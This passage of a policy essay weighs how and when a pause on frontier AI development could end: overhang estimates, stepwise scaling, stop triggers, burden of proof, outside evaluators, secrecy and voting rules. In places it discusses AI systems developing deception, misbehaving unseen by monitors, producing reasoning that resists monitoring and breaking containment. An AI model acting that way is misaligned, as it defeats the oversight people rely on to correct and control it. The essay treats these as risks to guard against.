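which is more than 10% once *q* passes 5.7%. A regulator who insisted on 7% would then be increasing the danger. The calculation assumes that the approved system, once built, can prevent the unapproved one from doing harm. If it can't, going first adds one risk to another.

The objection is that this rewards cheating. A government that wants permission to resume could start a covert project, or just let its rivals suspect one, and wait for the standard to fall. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate foreign progress. Other parties could also take each relaxation as a sign that restraint was ending, and might start covert projects of their own.

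Carlsmith's own analysis of the race shows why such expectations matter. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes ahead alone and 10% if neither side does. You may then prefer to do whatever your rival does, whether that is waiting or racing. Mutual waiting and mutual racing can each sustain themselves, so a rule based on the assumption that cheating is inevitable can help cause it.

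Still, a regulator can't ignore a covert project that really is about to overtake everyone. It can make cheating less attractive by trying to shut the project down before relaxing the standard, and by relaxing it only on evidence the other parties can check. It could also exclude the offender from any relaxation and withhold its share of new chips. These penalties would work much better against a company or a small state than against the United States or China.

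A regulator that lowers the standard should still ask for the best available estimate of the risk, and say publicly that it accepted a 10% risk because waiting looked worse, not because the system had become safer. If it instead pressed developers to produce a safety case showing 7%, nobody could tell later whether the research or the politics had changed.

### How large would the jump be?

Overhang is the hardware and algorithms that accumulate during a hold and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If the compute available for one training run grows 2.5-fold a year, a run after a three-year hold could be about 16 times as large as one before it, and better algorithms would multiply the resulting jump in capability.

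| Length of hold | Chips only | Algorithms also improve 1.6-fold a year | Algorithms also improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 4 times | 7.5 times |
| 3 years | 16 times | 64 times | 420 times |
| 5 years | 98 times | 1,000 times | 24,000 times |

Before any hold, the compute used for the largest models was growing about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Combined with 3-fold progress in algorithms, that is a 15-fold gain each year. A 16-fold jump is about one year of ordinary progress, and a 420-fold jump is a little over two. Without the hold, the same three years would have brought a gain of more than 3,000-fold, so the overhang doesn't cancel out the delay. The danger is that a developer could make the whole jump in a single training run, without intermediate models to show what was going wrong.

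Plan A would create an unusually large overhang because it deliberately expands compute while holding back software. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes runaway AI self-improvement about five times as fast. Self-improvement that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and a day or less if it collapsed in 2040. Companies in the scenario also publish algorithms that the parties then ban as too dangerous, and a country that broke the agreement could adopt all of them at once.

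How much the buildup of chips during a hold matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the agreement. If extinction was 99% likely anyway, faster progress after the hold can hardly raise the risk. If the risk was 10%, partly because a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, the extra chips could raise it a great deal.

One proposal is to make the new compute easy to destroy. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, within reach of the other's forces. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival country. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own, along with the factories and robots that could replace them. By then these would make up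 most of the physical economy. A few days of hesitation could be enough for the cheating country to win.

Forethought leans towards doing the reverse at first, by freezing the number of chips and raising capability slowly through software. That leaves less of an overhang, and governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy existing ones. But software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does, and it may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. Hidden chips would also matter more under a freeze. If the legal stock grew 3.3-fold a year, a hidden 1.5% would shrink to 0.04% of the total in three years, but under a freeze it would stay at 1.5%.

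Most holds would not follow Plan A, and the chips that accumulate during them would not necessarily be idle. Many would be serving customers or running alignment experiments, and a developer would have to interrupt that work to use all the chips in one training run. A regulator could make such a run harder by reserving some of the chips for safety research after the hold as well as during it.

### Resuming in steps

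A single release would let developers use the whole overhang as soon as they met the exit criterion. It requires only one decision and brings the benefits sooner. In a stepwise resumption, a regulator approves a limited increase and examines the result before deciding on the next increase.

The limit could apply to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, a regulator might allow a 3-fold increase every six months. Using up a 16-fold overhang would then take three steps, or 18 months, and using up a 420-fold overhang would take six steps, or three years.

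Small steps limit how far a developer can overshoot the point where a new problem appears. Suppose a new kind of deception first appears at 50 times the held level of effective compute. A developer that jumps straight to 420 times the held level will first encounter it in a system with more than eight times the compute at which it appears. With 3-fold steps, the developer goes to 3, 9, 27 and then 81 times the held level, and encounters the deception at about 1.6 times the compute at which it appears. The deception is then more likely to be crude enough for people to notice, though this isn't guaranteed.

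A cap on effective compute is only as reliable as the estimate of algorithmic progress used to set it, and those estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Regulators would therefore need a second limit based on tested capability, like the ceiling that the two governments raise together in Plan A. The developer would have to stop at whichever limit it reached first.

Improvements in chips and algorithms also keep adding to the overhang during the resumption. Caps that allow 3-fold growth every six months permit 9-fold growth a year. If chips and algorithms together improve 7.5-fold a year, a 420-fold backlog would take more than 30 years to clear. Governments would have to keep the caps as permanent regulation or limit the supply of chips as well. Lifting the caps after the first few successful steps would recreate the jump they were meant to prevent.

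**Each level needs fresh evidence.** Before each step, the developer could write down the ranges it expects for the new system's capabilities and rate of misbehavior. If the results fall outside those ranges, the developer understands its methods less well than it thought, even if the new system passes every test. The regulator would also need new tests for each step.

Six months is too short to reveal failures that appear only after a year of use. The regulator could allow some steps to go ahead while longer studies of earlier systems continue, but make every third step wait until those studies finish. This would slow the resumption and leave more time for it to break down. At the 6.7% yearly risk of breakdown, a three-year resumption has a 19% chance of collapsing before it ends. Covert projects would also make progress in the meantime, partly because reviewers who see each new method may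 leak it. One of Plan A's authors estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of all progress if developers published their research, compared with 7% under strict secrecy.

If a covert project is getting close, a regulator has to choose what to give up. Allowing a larger increase at each step would save time but bring back the danger of overshooting. Dropping the slowest studies is probably better if the new system will stay in a secure data centre, because people can keep watching it there before they release it.

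### When to stop again, and how to withdraw a model

A stepwise plan needs triggers, which are findings that automatically start a new hold. The parties should agree on the triggers before the first step, because people who have waited years for a system will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The triggers below are examples.

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The new system's capabilities exceed the predicted range | No further increase until researchers can explain why |
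| People discover serious misbehaviour that the monitors missed | Training stops and the system loses its access to tools |
| The system's reasoning becomes harder to monitor than an agreed limit | The developer returns to the previous design |
| Somebody steals the weights, or the system breaks containment | Every run that uses the same safeguards stops |

Sensitive triggers will sometimes stop work unnecessarily. If each of the four triggers has a 5% chance of a false alarm at every step, about 19% of steps will have at least one. That is tolerable if investigators can clear a false alarm in a few weeks. Developers would also have to test that the stopping mechanism works, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026.

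Stopping the next training run doesn't remove the system that caused the alarm. If customers reach that system over the internet, the developer can switch it off, provided the previous model is ready to take over. Hospitals and ministries that depend on the new system will resist losing it, so their contracts could require them to practise switching back. Nobody can recall published weights, so developers should not publish the weights of any system released during the resumption until the regulator has decided that it will never need to withdraw that system.

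Between rival states, even an unreleased model is hard to withdraw. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to the others, who would have to monitor even small groups of chips to make sure nobody was using the model. The methods used to train it would also remain known.

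For this reason, Barnett argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models rather than rely on containing them afterwards. Scaling in small steps gives people a chance to notice a problem early, but each step may still produce a model that the parties can never verifiably delete. Before approving a training run, a regulator should ask whether the world could cope if a rival kept a copy of the resulting model.

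## Who should decide that a hold may end, and who must prove what?

Each step of a resumption needs someone with the authority to approve it. It also needs a burden of proof, which sets who must make the case and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Developers should probably have to prove that resuming is safe enough, but whoever judges them should have to reconsider on fixed dates and give reasons for refusing. No existing body has the expertise, independence, access and legitimacy to make the decision alone.

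### Pause or moratorium?

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, prefers a moratorium to a pause. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of his interview with Rob Wiblin, development resumes automatically after a pause, while a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. A moratorium therefore shifts the burden of proof from people who want to extend the hold to people who want to end it.

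The choice of default matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a regulator reviews ten proposed systems and finds three clearly safe, two clearly dangerous and five uncertain. Under a pause, where the default is to resume, developers build eight. Under a moratorium, where the default is to wait, they build three. If two of the five uncertain systems are in fact dangerous, the pause lets through two dangerous systems, while the moratorium blocks three safe ones. A pause therefore tends towards premature release, and a moratorium towards an indefinite freeze.

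Ord argues that ordinary standards of evidence should apply to anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers. A company selling a new drug has to show that it is safe, rather than leaving patients to show that it is harmful. The main objection is that waiting also imposes risks on strangers. This weakens the argument but doesn't justify requiring the same level of proof from both sides, because waiting too long is easier to correct than a loss of control.

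The amount of proof required can matter more than who has to provide it. A moratorium that ends once safety is more likely than not would be weaker than a pause that its supporters can renew by raising any reasonable doubt about safety.

Developers and the regulator could also share the burden of proof. Developers would have to show that the risk of the next step is acceptably low. If the regulator refused to allow that step, it would have to say which evidence was missing and how further research could supply it. If no experiment under way could change the regulator's decision, that alone shouldn't end the hold, since the remaining risk might still be too high. But the regulator would have to justify the wait publicly rather than let the hold continue by default.

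### How a temporary hold becomes permanent

Ord thinks a long moratorium could become normal, in which case investors would stop betting on its end and governments would find it easier to maintain. He compares it with human cloning, which most researchers avoid because they don't want to do it rather than because inspectors watch every laboratory. This is an advantage for someone who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence. *Deconfusing pauses* argues instead that a moratorium of years or decades could be very good, but only if people eventually lift it. Its author would count a permanent ban as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could.

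Officials also have reasons to keep saying no. They will face an inquiry if they approve a system that kills people, but will rarely hear from the people who would have benefited from a safe system they refused. They add a test after each newly discovered failure, and nobody has much reason to remove an old one. Meanwhile, developers may disband the teams that could have prepared a convincing safety case.

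*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports an informal online conversation with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, who thinks politics would make unpausing "virtually impossible". But antra doubts that everyone would obey a ban on training new AIs for more than three or four years. Both forecasts could come true if the ban stayed in law after people had stopped obeying it. Careful developers would then remain idle while covert projects continued. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that reviewers should check both whether AI has become safe and whether the hold is still working.

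A sunset clause prevents a hold from continuing through inertia, but it gives power to anyone who can block a renewal. If a hold expires every three years and its supporters have an 80% chance of winning each vote, the hold has a 41% chance of lasting beyond the twelfth year. Investors who know this may fund the next training run in advance, then lobby against renewal to protect their money.

Scheduled reviews keep the moratorium's default but still force a decision. The authority could be required, every year for example, to vote on the hold and publish its estimate of the risk, the evidence it still lacks, and the dates when it expects that evidence. If it missed the deadline, the decision could pass to the legislature, since otherwise the authority could postpone the review indefinitely. A sunset clause is still useful if it applies to the authority rather than the hold. The authority's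 mandate and its members' terms could expire every few years while the limits on training stayed in force, which would address Carlsmith's concern about institutions that entrench themselves.

### How two research moratoria ended

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to the estimated danger, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience accumulated.

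The second hold lasted more than three years. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. It said the pause would last until it adopted a new policy on such research. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a review of each risky proposal before funding it.

Both holds ended when people had agreed on a way to judge experiments separately, not because anyone had proved the research safe. That is closer to approving one level of AI capability at a time than to declaring alignment solved. The gain-of-function case also shows that meeting a clear condition can be little evidence of safety, since a government can adopt a policy without reducing any danger.

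People disputed who should decide both times. At Asilomar, scientists ruled on their own field with little involvement from the public. The American government later reviewed gain-of-function proposals largely in private, and critics complained that outsiders couldn't check its reasoning. Both cases were also easier than AI. Biologists could learn from years of small experiments, and at Asilomar they planned to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Developers have no comparable way to make an AI system harmless if it escapes.

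### What can outside evaluators see?

A developer knows its own system best, but it also gains the most from resuming. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic judged their own pauses. Both promised in September to give embedded outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six companies signed a White House document later that month, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The commitment is voluntary, and the document indicated that no government regulation would follow for now.

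The early arrangements let evaluators see much but limited what they could tell the public. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer. Staff accompanied the evaluators on site, where they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

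OpenAI's agreements of November 16 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire seem better, at least judging by Apollo's account of its own terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learned from an employee and cannot establish independently, but it can say if OpenAI refuses. Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

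Money can compromise evaluators too. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would avoid the conflict but might not pay for many evaluators.

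Staffing is already a concern. METR sent six people to Anthropic with employee-level access. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* calls this a real step but says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. They would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice.

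Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A law protecting staff who answer an evaluator's questions would help more than a promise of access to documents.

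All these terms concern what evaluators may see and publish. They don't let evaluators decide whether a training run goes ahead. Perhaps evaluators shouldn't decide that, since those NPR interviewed think their science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as intended.

### Regulators, scientists and voters

A national regulator could demand access by law and wouldn't have to rely on a company's invitation or money. Carlsmith compares this arrangement to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building any. In the United States, however, CNBC reports that President Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and indicated that he will let them continue to police themselves.

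A regulator also needs experts who don't work for the companies it regulates. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* points out that if research stays secret, only company employees, who have a large conflict of interest, understand the latest systems. Rival companies could audit one another and would gladly report a reckless competitor, but they would all share an interest in opposing industry-wide rules.

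A scientific panel could supply the missing expertise, and its members wouldn't need to work for the government. They could estimate the chance that the next system will cause a catastrophe. But they couldn't determine scientifically how much risk people should accept or how much future generations should count, and the answer to the second question alone can shift the best end date by decades. If the panel announced a date, it would be making these ethical choices for everyone.

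Ord thinks neither Silicon Valley nor the West should decide before most of the world has seriously considered the question. If less than half of humanity wanted superintelligence, he says, it would be extraordinarily hard to justify building it. An agreement between the United States and China would fall well short of half, because the two countries have only a little over a fifth of the world's people. A worldwide referendum isn't realistic, but parliaments representing more than half the world's population could vote. Voters and parliaments can say what risks they would accept, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a particular safety case is sound.

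| Judge | Expertise | Independence | Access | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High | Very low | Complete | Very low |
| Embedded evaluators | High, but few people | Depends on who pays and who can redact | Whatever the company grants | Low |
| National regulator | Limited without outside help | Fairly high, if companies don't capture it | Whatever the law requires | High at home, low abroad |
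| Joint US–China body | Potentially high | Each side watches the other | Limited by secrecy | Two governments |
| Scientific panel | High | Depends on who appoints it | Whatever others grant | Low by itself |
| Voters | Low on technical questions | High, though open to persuasion | Published evidence only | Highest |

These weaknesses suggest dividing the decision. Embedded evaluators could gather the evidence, and a scientific panel could publish an estimate of the risk. A regulator could then check the estimate against a limit the legislature had set in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar separation inside a single large project, with one team estimating the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint and different people responsible for reducing it. Without this separation, people who had spent years making a system safe would also judge whether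 they had succeeded.

### The secrecy problem

Carlsmith doubts that rival states could share a regulator. Suppose the United States submits a safety case, including details of its algorithms, to an international body. If some of the reviewers come from China, or might secretly be working for it, American officials will assume that their algorithms have leaked. China would have the same worry about American reviewers. Leaked algorithms would also help any covert project using hidden chips, so each review could shorten how long the hold can last.

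The leading country has the most to lose from open review, which would give away much of the lead that a hold would preserve by freezing everyone in place. If the agreement then collapsed, the country couldn't recover what it had given away.

Carlsmith mentions more neutral reviewers and AI-assisted verification as possible ways around this problem. For example, an AI system could examine the secret evidence and report only whether it met the standard, though both countries would first have to trust that system. A dominant coalition could also avoid the problem by imposing a hold on its rivals while keeping its own secrets, but that would concentrate power.

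In Plan A, the AI Futures Project recommends publishing nearly all AI research, including code and algorithms. Model weights and some of the training data would stay inside guarded data centres, where anyone could buy computing time and run experiments on unfinished models. The transparency plan compares this with two more secretive arrangements.

| Arrangement | New algorithms that leak | Who can check a safety case |
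|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | About 67% | Anyone |
| Filtered transparency: auditors work inside a secure boundary and send out reports that both governments approve | About 47% | The auditors, with outsiders relying on their reports |
| Algorithmic security: researchers and auditors stay on site and send out almost nothing | About 14% | Only the auditors on site |

The project's members call these percentages very rough guesses and say they are not security experts. They prefer openness because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. The worst leaks would matter less if the parties held back new algorithms, as Plan A requires. Openness would also give companies less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors could copy them immediately. According to one of Plan A's authors, countries wouldn't need a single global regulator, since each national regulator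 could see the others' evidence and rules and negotiate over the differences.

Open research solves the problem of access but doesn't settle who decides. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes open research as the main way the parties would choose their regulations. In one part of its scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, the parties ban practices that most nations consider unsafe, with each nation "weighted by bargaining clout".

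*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that this is not a decision procedure. Each country could destroy much of the other's economy, so both would want to know beforehand how they would settle disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that the team would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed one, and that openness without it would still be better than the present situation. That is a fair defence of openness, but openness alone leaves the decision to end the hold, probably the most contested decision, to whichever country has more leverage at the time.

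Filtered transparency may be easier for governments to accept, but it has a serious flaw. Both sides must approve every report, so either could suppress an unfavourable finding. Apollo's terms at OpenAI suggest a partial remedy. The parties could agree that a government may remove secret details but not the auditors' conclusion, and that auditors may always state how much the redactions weaken that conclusion.

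### Who gains from an early or a late end?

An early end to the hold would benefit companies with a new system ready to train, investors who have paid for chips, any government that expects to win the race, and people too old or ill to wait. A late end would benefit companies that sell existing models, since no better product could replace theirs, as well as workers whose jobs are at risk and officials and safety researchers whose budgets depend on the hold. In the conversation about incentives, antra expects people who feel threatened by economic disruption to defend the hold and the most competent lobbyists to work against it, and doubts that a committee could resist either group.

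These interests change during a hold. A company or country that is behind benefits from the hold until it catches up, and then has as much reason as the leader to resume development. Ord warns that many developers could end up just below the limit, ready to race when it rises. Pressure to end the hold early may therefore be strongest after several years, when a race would also have more entrants.

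The rules can reduce conflicts of interest without excluding everyone who has a stake. Excluding them all would leave few experts, and a conflict doesn't show that somebody is wrong. A levy on all developers could pay evaluators the same amount whatever they found. Judges could serve a single fixed term, own no shares in AI companies and wait several years before working for one. They could also publish forecasts of how each approved system will perform in later tests, so that after a few rounds anyone could see which judges had been consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

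### Voting rules

Suppose nine experts vote on whether a system is safe enough, and each is right 80% of the time. The table below shows the results if their mistakes are independent. The last column adds a 5% chance that a dangerous system fools all nine.

| Votes needed | Chance of approving a safe system | Chance of approving a dangerous one | The same, if 5% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
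| 6 of 9 | 91% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 9 of 9 | 13% | Under 0.001% | 5.0% |

Requiring unanimity blocks nearly all safe systems. If some dangerous systems can fool everyone, unanimity provides almost no more protection than seven votes.

Approval by a bare majority becomes risky if developers can keep applying, even if it looks tolerable for a single vote. If each vote has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, ten independent votes have an 18% chance of at least one wrong approval. Requiring six panel members to approve reduces that to 3%. The panel could also refuse to vote again until the developer has new evidence.

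The two-thirds rule works best when some members have already made up their minds. If one of the nine always votes no, unanimity is impossible, but a safe system still has an 80% chance of getting the six votes needed for two-thirds. If one always votes yes, a bare majority approves a dangerous system 5.6% of the time, compared with 1% under the two-thirds rule.

Between states, a veto may be unavoidable. If the United States and China are the only members, any majority requires both to agree, and neither is likely to give a third country the deciding vote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, requires consensus for all proactive decisions by its Executive Council. A technical body can act quickly, but any council member can veto its decisions. One government could therefore keep the hold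 in place after every other member thought it should end.

The same veto could weaken the hold. As algorithms improve, the compute cap has to be lowered, and a member that wanted to resume could block the reductions. To prevent this, the parties could agree in advance that the cap falls each year unless the council votes to stop the reduction.

Stopping should require fewer votes than resuming, because a short unnecessary delay usually does much less harm than a missed warning. For example, any one member could order a 60-day stop, which would lapse unless most of the others voted to extend it. Members who repeatedly used this power without good evidence could lose it for a year.
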